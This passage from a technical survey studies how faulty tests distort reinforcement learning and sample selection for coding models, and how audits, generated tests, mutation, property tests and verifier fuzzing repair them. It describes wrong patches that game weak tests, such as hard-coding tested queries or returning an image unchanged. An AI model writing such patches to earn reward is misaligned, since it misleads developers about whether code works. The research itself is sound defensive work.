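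Two of the researchers checked a sample of assertions without seeing the models' verdicts. For 33 of the 45 flagged assertions, both agreed that the issue and the code left the tested detail open. Of the 30 unflagged assertions, one researcher thought the same of only three and the other of only one. The models therefore seem to have found a real fault, though the 55% may be somewhat too high, since about a quarter of the sampled flags did not convince both researchers.

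The errors were much more common on tasks that looked hard. The researchers had a base model with 9 billion parameters attempt each task eight times. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of those it never solved had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Including tasks that the audit repaired raises these figures to 83% and 28%. The Qwen Team had also found that unsolved tasks are often poor ones.

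The gap remained among tasks with a single fail-to-pass test, at 62% against 12%. This suggests that the pattern is not just a result of tasks with more tests being both harder and more likely to contain a bad test.

The repairs give more direct evidence. On repaired tasks, the base model passed an average of 2.1 more attempts out of eight. The average did not change on unrepaired tasks that the researchers measured again. In one task from Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, the test required the exact error message "No policy is associated with the given resource." Once the issue included that message, the model went from zero successes to seven. But some of the improvement may come from hints. In a task from DVC, a tool for managing data versions, the model also went from zero to seven, but the added requirement had to name a function, which also revealed where to make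 the fix.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for false positives among 1,854 distinct patches that had passed on audited tasks. They counted a patch as wrong only if both models classified it as wrong and a script showed that it changed behaviour shared by the original code and the reference fix. By that rule, 26.1% were false positives. Another 37.3% remained undecided, partly because the rule cannot detect a patch that fixes only half the problem. When the two researchers checked 15 of the supposed false positives, one judged 10 of the patches incorrect and the other judged 12 incorrect. False positives were common at every level of difficulty, whereas false negatives were concentrated on the tasks the model never solved.

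### Learning the exact wording

A task from pandas, a Python library for data analysis, shows how a false negative affects GRPO. The task is to phase out passing JSON text directly to the read_json function and have users wrap the text in a StringIO object instead. The issue doesn't specify wording for the deprecation warning, but the hidden test requires the wording from the reference fix.

In one group of eight samples, all eight added a warning. Two used the required wording and passed, while four others failed only the test that checks the wording. With two rewards of 1 and six of 0, the two successful samples get an advantage of +1.73 under the formula given earlier, and the other six get −0.58. If those four had also passed, their advantage would have been +0.58. (The study used a variant of GRPO with different scaling, but the signs would be the same.) The update therefore made four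 patches less likely because of their wording and made the required wording more likely.

This error is systematic, unlike the random errors that some theories of noisy rewards assume. Across six groups, eight samples earned the reward and 15 others failed only this test. When Zhang and colleagues removed the check on the message, 11 of those 15 passed.

The required sentence is in public code, so the model may have seen it during its original training. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but OpenAI found a clear case of it with another model. The tests for one Django task need a parameter named edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was introduced in about Django 4.1. It also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Rewarding a policy for passing tests like these can reinforce its memory of a project's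 history.

Another Moto task rewards doing more than the user asked. The issue is a request for one function to return its results in pages, but a hidden test checks that a second function does too. Of 40 training samples, 30 failed only that test. The only sample that changed the second function was also the only one rewarded.

### Why dropping unsolved tasks does not help much

Before training begins, developers often remove tasks that the model never solves. Most of those tasks turned out to have faulty tests, so this filter catches some of the faults an audit would find, with less work. In the sample of 512 original tasks, it would remove 57 of the 142 faulty ones and leave the other 85.

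The 57 faulty tasks that the base model never solved had almost no effect on training, though, because GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every sample fails. Zhang and colleagues traced 3,840 groups through three training runs and found 2,365 in which the samples received different rewards. Only 21 of these came from those 57 tasks. A filter on pass rates keeps the other 85 faulty tasks, which the base model sometimes solved, and they supplied 461 of the 2,365 groups, or 19.5%.

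A filter that discards groups with equal rewards has the same weakness. In the pandas example the rewards differ, so both filters would keep the task. You can't tell from the rewards that the samples differ in wording.

A faulty task can still provide a useful training signal, because its other assertions may reject patches that are wrong. To estimate how often the faulty assertions mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them from 20 of the sometimes-solved tasks where this was possible and reran the failed samples. About 30% then passed. In this small subset, 26 of the 49 groups with differing rewards, the groups from which GRPO learned, contained at least one patch that had been penalised only because of a suspect requirement.

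Filtering out tasks that the base model has never solved also removes good hard tasks, because a pass rate of zero before training doesn't distinguish them from faulty ones. During training, 7.6% of attempts at never-solved tasks in the audited training set earned the reward, compared with 0.8% of attempts at the faulty never-solved tasks in the original set.

### Training on audited tasks

For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on several sets of 512 tasks. The original and audited sets had the same number of never-solved tasks and nearly the same average pass rate. A filtered set replaced the never-solved original tasks with ones the base model sometimes solved. The last set added new tests to the audited tasks to catch false positives. They trained on each set three times, with different random seeds.

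The table shows average held-out scores on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 638 from SWE-Bench Pro V2. Scores are the percentage of attempts that solved a task. The final column averages the gains on the two benchmarks.

| Training set | Verified | Pro V2 | Gain over base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2 | 53.8 | |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 | +1.4 |
| Original, filtered by pass rate | 61.3 | 51.4 | +0.9 |
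| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 | +3.9 |
| Audited, with added tests | 62.6 | 57.3 | +4.5 |

Training on audited tasks gave scores 2.4 points higher on Verified and 2.7 points higher on Pro V2 than training on the original tasks. The original set was already a fairly strong baseline, because the researchers had excluded tasks with defective pull requests or badly underspecified issues. Only 15% of its tasks were never solved, compared with 54% in the pool they came from, so auditing might help more with an unfiltered collection.

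The difference is small, so three runs on each set leave some doubt. On each benchmark, the best run on original tasks beat the worst run on audited tasks. Averaged over both benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than any run on original tasks. If the choice of set made no difference, the audited runs would take the top three places by chance one time in 20.

The filtered set did no better than the original on average, although its tasks were easier. One bad run accounts for much of this result. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain rises from 0.9 to 2.3 points, which is higher than the original set's but still lower than the audited set's. The results therefore give good reason to doubt that filtering can replace an audit, but much weaker reason to think that filtering does harm.

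It is also unclear which part of the audit helped. The filtered set produced the most groups with differing rewards, 70.8% against 65.9% for the audited set, so the number of such groups cannot explain the gain. The audited set had fewer misleading rewards and more hard tasks that the policy could eventually solve, and the experiment does not separate these effects. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired issue, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of removing and replacing faulty tasks.

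These findings come from one base model, one agent program, one task collection and 80 training steps. The benchmarks used for the held-out scores also have strict and weak tests, and Zhang and colleagues assume these flaws affect all the training sets alike. This may not be exactly true, because a policy trained to reproduce unstated wording could have an advantage on tests that require it. If so, the benchmarks would understate the benefit of the audit.

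### Tests added against false positives

The added tests had no detectable effect on held-out scores. Compared with the audited set alone, the change was −0.1 points on Verified and +1.1 on Pro V2, well within the variation between runs. The tests did reject wrong patches, lowering the average training reward by about 13 points on the tasks that received them. But when Zhang and colleagues applied the same tests to patches from policies trained without them, the reward fell by about as much, so training with the tests had barely changed how often the policy passed them.

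One likely reason is that the new tests covered only 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives. Many other tasks had no passing patch, apart from the reference fix, that the researchers could use to confirm that a new test was fair. Held-out scores are also a poor measure of improvement here because the benchmarks' own tests accept wrong patches too, so a policy that wrote fewer wrong patches might not score higher.

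Liu, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) did find a benefit from stronger tests in *Arctic-SWE*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4,889 tasks whose tests they had identified as weak, once with the original tests and once with stronger ones. With the stronger tests, the model scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps. With the original tests, its best score in 350 steps was 55.5%. Every task in this study had new tests, which may explain the different result. However, most of the study's comparisons used a single run for each condition.

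## Repairing and strengthening test suites

Adding a test requires choosing an input and deciding what a correct program should do with it. Choosing inputs is easy to automate, but determining the correct result is harder, so many methods obtain it by running a program that is already trusted.

### Generated inputs and trusted solutions

Competition problems suit this approach because they specify the allowed inputs and usually have accepted solutions from competitors. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to build tests for such problems.

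For each problem, the model reads the statement and a correct solution, then writes a validator, a short program that checks whether an input obeys the stated limits. It writes ten small inputs directly. For larger inputs, it writes a generator, a program that returns a random valid input, and the pipeline runs the generator 20 times. If the answers fall into categories such as "yes" and "no", the model writes a generator for each category. With a single generator, nearly all the random inputs might have the answer "no", and a program that always prints "no" would pass.

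The model also describes flawed solutions that a competitor might write and builds inputs that make them fail. In one example problem, the task is to decide whether a number from 1 to 100 is the sum of two positive even numbers. A program that answers "yes" for every even number is wrong only for 2, and a set of 20 random inputs would miss that case about four times in five.

The validator discards inputs that break the rules. The pipeline then runs up to eight human solutions on the remaining inputs. If two solutions give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of these inputs, the outputs they agree on become the expected answers. The model calls cost an average of $0.23 per problem.

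This failed for 18% of the 32,500 problems tried. The most common reason, at 6.6%, was that all the supposedly correct solutions were wrong. The researchers had already dropped nearly a third of their original collection, because those problems had no trusted solution or did not use plain text for input and output.

He and colleagues measured the accuracy of their tests by comparing the tests' verdicts with official ones. Three models wrote ten programs for each of 1,253 problems. The researchers got official verdicts by running some programs on an archive of official tests and submitting a sample of the others to the contest site. They also used human submissions to 800 problems. The table compares the new tests with those of two older collections, TACO and CodeContests. Each cell gives precision (the share of accepted programs that are correct), then recall (the share of correct programs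 that the tests accept).

| Programs written by | TACO | CodeContests | HardTestGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0% / 79.0% | 51.6% / 86.0% | 79.2% / 91.7% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% / 75.4% | 84.7% / 89.0% | 93.2% / 96.5% |
| People | 81.5% / 80.8% | 77.9% / 86.3% | 79.1% / 93.0% |

On programs written by models, the new tests did better than TACO's on both measures. On human programs, their precision was slightly lower. He et al. suggest that weaker programmers more often write code that gives the right output but runs too slowly, which large inputs expose. Of the models' wrong programs, 30.0% exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9% of the human ones. On the hardest group of problems, only 56% of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs that passed the new tests were correct, though the figure for TACO's tests was 18%.

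The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with each set of tests. On 105 held-out problems, pass@1 was 38.5% before training, 37.0% after training with TACO's tests and 39.4% after training with the new tests. Pass@10 was 56.2%, 57.1% and 64.8%, respectively. The gap between the two trained models is equivalent to fewer than three problems in pass@1 and about eight in pass@10, so the pass@10 result is more convincing.

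*Themis*, by Ye, Liu and colleagues, follows much the same steps. A model writes a validator and a generator for ordinary, extreme and complex inputs, and a reference solution supplies the outputs. *Themis* then shortens each suite by keeping the tests that expose wrong solutions. Models of different sizes write these solutions to imitate programmers of different skill. This cut the suites to about 20 tests per problem, a fifth of their former size.

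When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the tests, the full suites rejected 95.6% of wrong solutions and the short ones 94.7%, compared with 89.3% for TACO's own tests. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote them, the full suites rejected only 87.3%. These results are weaker evidence than a comparison with official verdicts, because the wrong solutions were artificial and produced by the same method that guided the shortening, and because the rejection rate doesn't account for correct programs that the tests reject.

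Ye and colleagues report training gains of 3% to 5%, but that is relative to untrained models. Compared with training on TACO's own tests, the gain was 0.8 to 1.8 points across four models with 7 billion parameters. (The paper prints a larger gain for one of them, but the average it gives, 56.7, does not match the three scores behind it, which average 53.9.)

Both methods depend on how well a model can anticipate faults. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) found that all the models it evaluated had difficulty with harder faults and performed well below human experts. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

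### Differential testing

Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and lists the inputs on which their results differ. EvalPlus and PatchDiff work this way. In Rajan's version, a model reads the issue, the reference fix and the candidate patches, then writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks which inputs the issue mentions. The method runs the script twice on the reference fix and drops any input whose result changes, since the cause may be chance or timing. It then runs the script once on each candidate.

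The method misses any fault that both programs share. When they differ, the reference fix is not always better. In Rajan's check of SWE-smith's training data, 15 of the patches that differed followed the issue more closely than the reference fix. An input on which the two programs differ is a good candidate for a new test, but someone still has to decide the expected result.

### Mutation testing

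Mutation testing measures how well a test suite catches faults. It makes many copies of a correct program, each with one small deliberate fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus or a deleted branch, and runs the suite on every copy. The result is the share of copies that the suite rejects and a list of those that pass.

Deleting the branch that averages the two middle elements of an even-length list breaks a correct median function, but the three assertions used earlier still pass because they all use odd-length lists. Anyone reading the list of surviving copies will find this one and can see that the suite needs an even-length test.

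Some small edits don't change what the program does, so no fair test could reject the edited copies, and a person may have to sort them out. Small edits may also be unlike the mistakes that models make, so it can be better to use realistic wrong solutions. In the Arctic-SWE study, Liu and colleagues had a model write plausible but wrong patches from each issue and ran them through the verifier used in training. The verifier gave full reward to such a patch on 5,351 (30.0%) of the 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual check with the reference fix.

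One of these tasks came from the image library Pillow. The issue reported that inverting a black-and-white image raised an error. The only test that counted towards the reward called the inversion function without checking its result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned full reward.

Another way to test a verifier is to put faults into the outputs it checks. Rajan corrupted the reference outputs of 40 scientific tasks in known ways, such as scaling numbers or shuffling rows. Five of the tasks' verifiers accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations of the optima were not numbers. Rajan's attacking model had found none of these five weaknesses.

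### Property-based tests

A property-based test checks a relation that must hold between inputs and outputs, so nobody has to work out the correct outputs in advance. It needs a written statement of the relation and a generator of random inputs, and it reports any generated input that breaks the relation.

Adding 10 to every element of a list must raise the median by 10. The faulty function that returns the upper middle element satisfies this property. Reversing the sign of every element must also reverse the sign of the median. The faulty function fails this test because it returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] and −2 instead of −3 for [−1, −2, −3, −4]. Almost any random even-length list exposes the fault. But both properties also hold for the mean, so a function that computed the mean would pass every such test, however many random lists the generator produced.

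Properties are especially useful when a task has several right answers. He and colleagues found that 25.4% of their problems needed a special function to judge the output. One such problem is to find two different numbers in a given range, one divisible by the other. The judging function checks these conditions on the pair the program prints. But GPT-4o wrote these functions too, and a function that checks a condition the problem does not impose would reject correct programs.

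### Fuzzing the verifier

Even with good tests, the code that runs them and reads the results can have faults. To find such faults, Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, argues for fuzzing the verifier before training starts, which means running it on many odd or malformed model outputs. The method needs outputs already known to be right or wrong and a stricter verifier for comparison. An output that the verifier under test accepts but the stricter one rejects points to a likely fault.

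Ray tried this on simple verifiers with planted bugs. The code verifier accepted any program that printed the expected text, whatever its function returned. It accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring the right return value reduced that number to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero. With the verifiers for arithmetic answers and JSON tool calls, a simple search found, within four attempts in every trial, a wrong output that the verifier accepted.

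Because Ray planted the bugs, these rates don't indicate how often real verifiers fail. In a test of existing software, a standard JSON validator accepted none of 80 wrong outputs, but only because it could not parse any of them. A verifier that rejects everything has no false positives, so a fuzzing set also needs correct outputs. Ray's 100 code cases contained no correct outputs, but a smaller set of 20 programs had four, and the strict verifier accepted all four.

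### Every added test can reject a correct program

If a program must pass every test, adding a test can only turn acceptances into rejections, so the false-positive rate cannot rise and the false-negative rate cannot fall. How much each rate changes depends on whether the task requires the result that the new test expects.

In HardTestGen, adding larger and more difficult inputs to the ten small ones raised precision on programs written by a 7-billion-parameter model from 42.4% to 79.2%, while recall fell only from 92.3% to 91.7%. The expected outputs came from human solutions that agreed with each other.

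The trade-off can be much worse when a model writes the assertions itself. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block wrong patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) failed, so adding them would have made the suites reject the accepted human solution. Six of the bad tests were examined more closely, and their errors included a wrong import path and an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation.

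Rajan also asked a model to judge whether each test would block the wrong patch. Over four runs of the experiment the judge answered yes 92 times, and running the code could settle 61 of those cases:

| What happened when the test ran | Cases |
|---|---|
| Passed on the reference fix and failed on the wrong patch | 31 |
| Failed on the reference fix | 14 |
| Passed on both, so blocked nothing | 16 |

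The judge was therefore wrong about half the time. When Rajan first discarded tests that failed on the reference fix, the judge was still wrong in 16 of 42 cases. In the run without that filter, the judge rated seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

The experiment covers few tasks and uses an old model to write the tests. Rajan later applied the method to 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's training data, running the code to decide each case, and obtained a working test for 290. So models can write useful repair tests if something other than a model's opinion decides which to keep.

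### A rule for new tests and its limits

Rajan's experiment implies that a new test should be kept only if it passes on the reference fix and fails on the wrong patch. The first condition removes broken tests, and the second removes tests that don't detect the wrong patch.

But the rule involves only two programs. The Astropy test that accepts only one exact error message would satisfy the rule for any wrong patch that prints a different message or none, and would still reject correct fixes that word the message differently.

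Rajan's audit of DeepSWE shows how hard it is to tell whether this has happened. The audit produced tests for 12 confirmed wrong patches from eight tasks, and all the tests satisfied the rule. Rajan ran these tests on all 437 patches from the public leaderboard that had passed the original tests for those tasks. The new tests rejected 31, including the 12 known wrong patches. Nobody has reviewed the other 19. They may also be wrong, or the new tests may reject them unfairly.

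Liu and colleagues looked for unfair tests much as the SWE-Gym audit did, by having a model write alternative fixes. The model classified the tests of 3,143 tasks (17.6%) as too restrictive. In one task, the issue said that a program's help text omitted an option. A patch that added the option to the printed text received no reward because the test also required the function to return the text. Here too, a model decided whether the alternative was correct.

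### What a large repair costs

When Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro, they had people write the alternative solutions. After one engineer edited a task's instructions, a second engineer wrote a solution from the new text without having seen the original task or the reference fix. The team kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

The team first repaired 40 of the packaged environments in which the tests run. An automated audit then flagged 387 of the 731 tasks, and engineers revised them. Two further audits flagged 200 tasks, which 23 engineers spent a total of 404 hours reviewing, or about two hours per task. That total does not seem to include the revisions after the first audit. After a final review of the whole set, the team had repaired 391 tasks and retired 89, leaving 642 in the released benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro V2.

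Few of these repairs made the tests stronger. The main repair was to the grading software or the environment in 228 tasks, and in 119 it added a previously unstated requirement to the instructions. The engineers generally did not write new tests. Of the 34 tasks whose main defect was insufficient testing, they discarded 33 and added a single assertion to the other.

Weak tests therefore remained. For example, Rajan's attacking model got a wrong patch accepted on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One patch was supposed to rewrite database-style queries in general, but it was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that refused only the two arguments used in the tests.

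The design of the last two audits probably explains part of this. In one, a model compared the instructions with the tests and the reference fix without running anything. In the other, a model examined failed attempts, which is a good way to find false negatives but could not find false positives, because those are wrong patches that pass. Rajan later produced a test for each of the 23 tasks that met the rule above.

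### Training with stronger tests

Liu and colleagues tried to repair the 5,351 test suites that had accepted a wrong patch. They told a model to add only checks that followed from the issue or from the project's established public behaviour. The model produced usable new versions of 4,909 suites (91.7%), typically adding about 30 lines to each.

Some of the changes corrected simple mistakes. One test contained `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, which looks as if it checks that the list has one element. However, `assertTrue` uses its second argument as the failure message, so any non-empty list passes. The new version compares the list with its exact expected contents.

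The researchers accepted a new suite if the reference fix passed it and the code from before the fix failed it. This is weaker than Rajan's rule, because a suite can reject the unfixed code and still accept a wrong patch. They added a check against wrong patches after the training suites were finished, and ran it on only 20 tasks. Some of the suites used in training may therefore still accept the patch that got them flagged.

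Even so, the model trained with the stronger tests scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at every step where the researchers compared the two. By step 250, all eight of its attempts passed on 29.0% of the training tasks, compared with 40.9% for the model trained on the original tests. One would expect this gap if the original tests had been accepting wrong patches, but the two models had by then learned different things, so the figures describe different sets of patches.

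In the study's other experiments, average differences of up to about two points were within the variation between runs of one method, so the lead of 3.6 points over the best score with the original tests is probably more than chance. The result still needs repeating because most of the study's comparisons rest on single runs, and particularly because the tests added to SWE-Gym had no detectable effect on held-out scores.

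## Choosing among many samples with an imperfect test suite

Stronger tests let fewer wrong programs through, but some usually still pass. How much these matter depends on how hard the task is for the model. This is clearest in rejection sampling, where a developer uses the tests only to choose among samples. The model writes programs for a task until one passes, and the developer submits that program as the answer or keeps it as a training example.

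### Coverage and selected accuracy

Repeated sampling is attractive because a model that rarely solves a task may still solve it eventually. If each sample is correct with probability p, and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of N is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Coverage is the probability that at least one sample is correct. If each sample has probability p = 0.01 of being correct, 100 independent samples give a coverage of 63%, but something still has to pick a correct program out of the 100.

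The gap between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answer can be large. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined 10,000 answers from the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. Coverage reached 98%, but the most common answer was correct only about 43% of the time.

Coverage can also grow more slowly than the average success rate suggests. The same model solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average, which would give 96% coverage after ten tries if every problem were equally hard. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model gave limited help because the two models tended to fail on the same problems.

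### The share of accepted programs that are correct

Let *a* be the share of correct programs that a test suite accepts and *b* the share of wrong ones, which is the false-positive rate. A sample is both correct and accepted with probability p·a, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)·b. The share of accepted programs that are correct is therefore

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Suppose a suite accepts every correct program and 10% of wrong ones, so a = 1 and b = 0.1. If the model solves the task 20% of the time, the share of accepted programs that are correct is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08), or 71%. If it solves the task 1% of the time, the share is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099), or 9%. The tests are equally good in both cases, but wrong programs outnumber correct ones 4 to 1 on the easier task and 99 to 1 on the harder one.

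N does not appear in this formula. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that something passes, but it doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct. The table shows both effects for the same suite, with a random accepted program submitted each time:

| Samples | Coverage, p = 0.2 | Submission correct, p = 0.2 | Coverage, p = 0.01 | Submission correct, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
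| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 89% | 69% | 10% | 6% |
| 100 | over 99% | 71% | 63% | 9% |

So a developer who would submit a random accepted program may as well stop sampling once one is accepted. In Iyengar's simulations on competition problems, this gave about the same success rate with 5% to 25% less computation.

False negatives do less harm here than false positives. If no incorrect programs pass the tests (b = 0), rejecting half of the correct ones only means drawing more samples. If 10% of incorrect programs pass (b = 0.1) and 20% of samples are correct (p = 0.2), rejecting half of the correct ones also lowers the share of passing programs that are correct from 71% to 56%.

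Real test suites show the effect of difficulty. When He and colleagues checked the older TACO tests against official verdicts, 96% of a 7-billion-parameter model's passing programs were correct on the easiest problems. The figure fell to 76%, 54% and 18% on successively harder groups. Harder problems may also have weaker tests, so the fall may not be due to p alone.

### Can a weak model sample its way to the level of a strong one?

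Stroebl and colleagues tested this in 2024 on models ranging from Vicuna 7B and Code Llama 7B to GPT-4o. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the verifier and the extended EvalPlus tests as ground truth. Each model generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

The share of programs passing the original tests that also pass the extended tests is the accuracy a model would reach with unlimited samples. This ceiling was lower for weaker models on both benchmarks, and for many of them it was below the accuracy of a single GPT-4o sample, so no amount of resampling would let them match it. On the original tests alone, resampling could make them look as good as stronger models. For example, one program that was meant to return the positive numbers in a list also converted each one to an integer, and it passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

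Some of the measured false positives were probably correct programs, because the extended tests have faults too. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP tasks on which the extended tests failed every accepted program from every model. They expected the remaining ambiguities to affect weak and strong models alike, but did not test this. The specific ceilings are also for models from 2024 or earlier.

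Iyengar reports replicating the link between a model's ability and its false positives, but measures something different. Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. Iyengar measures b, the share of wrong programs that pass, and finds that it rises, from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval. These findings can both be true because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, even though a larger share of them pass. A model with p = 0.1 and b = 0.015 has 88% of its accepted programs correct, while one with p = 0.8 and b = 0.31 has 93%.

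The HumanEval and MBPP samples came from Stroebl and colleagues' own release, so this is more a reanalysis than an independent replication. Iyengar found the same ordering on a third benchmark, CodeContests, using other samples. b therefore depends on the model as well as the test suite, and a developer who changes the model has to measure it again. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar shift in a verifier that works without reference answers. It rejected 68% of wrong outputs from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one.

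### When wrong answers have a cost

So far, submitting a wrong program has counted the same as submitting nothing, but in practice a hidden bug can be worse than no answer. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each correct submission a reward of 1 and each false positive a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even though sampling was treated as free. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

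This is consistent with the formula, in which the number of samples makes no difference, because the formula describes a single task and a limit on attempts applies to many. Easy tasks tend to produce an accepted program early, so the tasks still running after several rejections are mostly hard ones.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two kinds of task, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The language model solves easy tasks, 58% of the total, with probability 0.87 and hard ones with probability 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. Those values give the following:

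| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Correct share of programs accepted on this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |

If the penalty for a false positive equals the benefit of a correct program, an attempt is worthwhile only while more than half of the accepted programs are correct, so the developer should stop after two. If the penalty is four times the benefit, the share must exceed 80%, and the developer should stop after one. If it is ten times the benefit, the share must exceed 91%, which even the first attempt does not reach.

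The best limit on attempts varies a lot between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of false positives rose only gradually with more attempts, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### What the ROC curve says about the limit

Some verifiers return a score instead of a verdict, so a developer can raise the threshold for acceptance. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the limits of this approach.

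A higher threshold generally accepts fewer wrong outputs but also fewer correct ones. Plotting a against b for every threshold gives the verifier's ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic"). The strictest thresholds lie at the end of the curve where b is close to zero. Since the selection formula depends only on p and the ratio of a to b, the accuracy that a very strict threshold can reach depends on that ratio at this end, which is the slope of the curve there. If the slope is m, accuracy approaches

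p·m / (p·m + 1 − p)

With p = 0.2, a slope of 10 gives a limit of 71% and a slope of 100 gives 96%. If some threshold accepts a few correct outputs and no wrong ones, the limit is 100%. The limit depends on how often the verifier is wrong about the outputs it scores highest, and its average accuracy may indicate little about that.

The same limit holds for best-of-N, which draws N samples and returns the one with the highest score. Results with a small N don't reveal the limit, because they depend mostly on other parts of the curve. Dorner and colleagues tested this with language models that scored answers to maths questions. On one question, several verifiers had almost the same accuracy for up to three samples and then diverged. On the full GSM8K test set, a 4-billion-parameter verifier did about as well as a 32-billion-parameter one at first but fell behind as N grew.

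The strictest threshold a test suite can set is passing every test, so its limit is the share of fully passing programs that are correct, as in the original formula. Exceeding that limit requires new tests or some other source of information.

Dorner and colleagues also connect this limit to reinforcement learning, which often penalises a policy for moving away from the original model. They prove that as this penalty shrinks to zero, the best policy for a pass/fail reward produces accepted outputs in the same proportions as the original model. On a single task, that policy is exactly as accurate as rejection sampling, though verifier errors can also affect the individual training updates that lead to it.

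### Comparing the accepted programs

Differential testing can draw more information from the accepted programs. Suppose several programs pass the three odd-length tests for the median function used earlier. Running the programs on [1, 2, 3, 4] splits them into those that return 2.5, those that return 3 and perhaps some that return 2.

*Semantic Voting* (2026) groups programs that behave identically on a set of generated inputs and returns the shortest program from the largest group. *CoSPlay* (2026) keeps the programs that pass the most tests, then breaks ties by grouping. Such methods assume, as *UCoder* (2025) puts it, that "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse".

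If that holds, voting can be more accurate than the selection formula predicts. In the example with p = 0.01, 9% of accepted programs are correct. If the other 91% are spread evenly over 20 different faults, each fault accounts for less than 5%, so the correct programs form the largest group. A random choice among accepted programs is right 9% of the time however many samples are drawn, but with enough samples the vote is almost always right.

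But models often repeat the same mistake. If 40% of accepted programs are correct and the other 60% share one fault, a random choice is right 40% of the time, while a vote over many samples is almost always wrong. The correct programs may also disagree with each other, because the task allows several answers or doesn't specify what to do in a rare case. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) notes that strict matching splits a group if its programs differ on even one rare input. Its method instead chooses the program that disagrees least with the others.

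A vote also can't detect a fault that every accepted program shares, or one that the generated inputs never trigger. Disagreement is still a useful warning. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) uses it to decide whether to accept an answer or pass the problem to another set of models.

### Training sets made from passing samples

When developers use programs that pass the tests as training data, the selection formula gives the share of correct examples. Suppose half of the tasks have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0.01, with the same suite as before. If developers draw ten samples per task and keep every accepted program, 46% of the examples are wrong. Sampling until each task has exactly one passing program raises this to 60%, because the hard tasks then supply half of the set. Developers may want that balance so that the model trains on more hard problems,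 but it also increases the share of false positives.

Real collections can contain a much smaller share of wrong fixes than this example, as we saw with the released trajectories. But wrong fixes can also persist as the model improves. Zhang and colleagues report that in the SWE-Gym study, on the tasks that received extra tests, those tests rejected about 19% of the patches that had passed the audited suites, and this share did not fall during training.

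Training on false positives may give a model other bad habits. Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow rules on naming, comments and line length, and found that false positives broke these rules more often than correct programs did. They suspect that a weak model with imperfect tests can't produce data good enough to train a competitive reasoning model, but they did not train one to test this.

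He and colleagues did train on selected samples. For each of 4,989 problems, they took one response that Qwen3-4B had written itself, and fine-tuned the model on passing, failing or randomly chosen responses. They then tested it on the same 105 held-out problems as in their GRPO experiment:

| Training examples | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Passing | 36.0% | 60.0% |
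| Failing | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Random | 32.8% | 57.1% |

Passing examples were the best of the three, but even they lowered pass@1. Their gain in pass@10 was about four problems. The random mixture had a lower pass@1 than failing examples alone, which is hard to explain except as noise, so the experiment only modestly supports filtering.

Filtering also discards useful work, including correct programs that the tests reject. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) kept a coding agent's failed trajectories and had a language model mark the faulty steps. The agent still saw those steps during training but did not learn to reproduce them. This method improved the resolution rate on SWE-bench Verified by 3.7%, compared with 2.4% when failed trajectories were discarded.

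## What errors in the reward do to training

When a developer uses tests only to choose among samples, each verdict affects one program, but in reinforcement learning it also changes the policy. If a verdict is wrong, later verdicts can outweigh the error or repeat it until the policy learns it. The outcome depends mostly on whether the policy can reproduce what caused the error.

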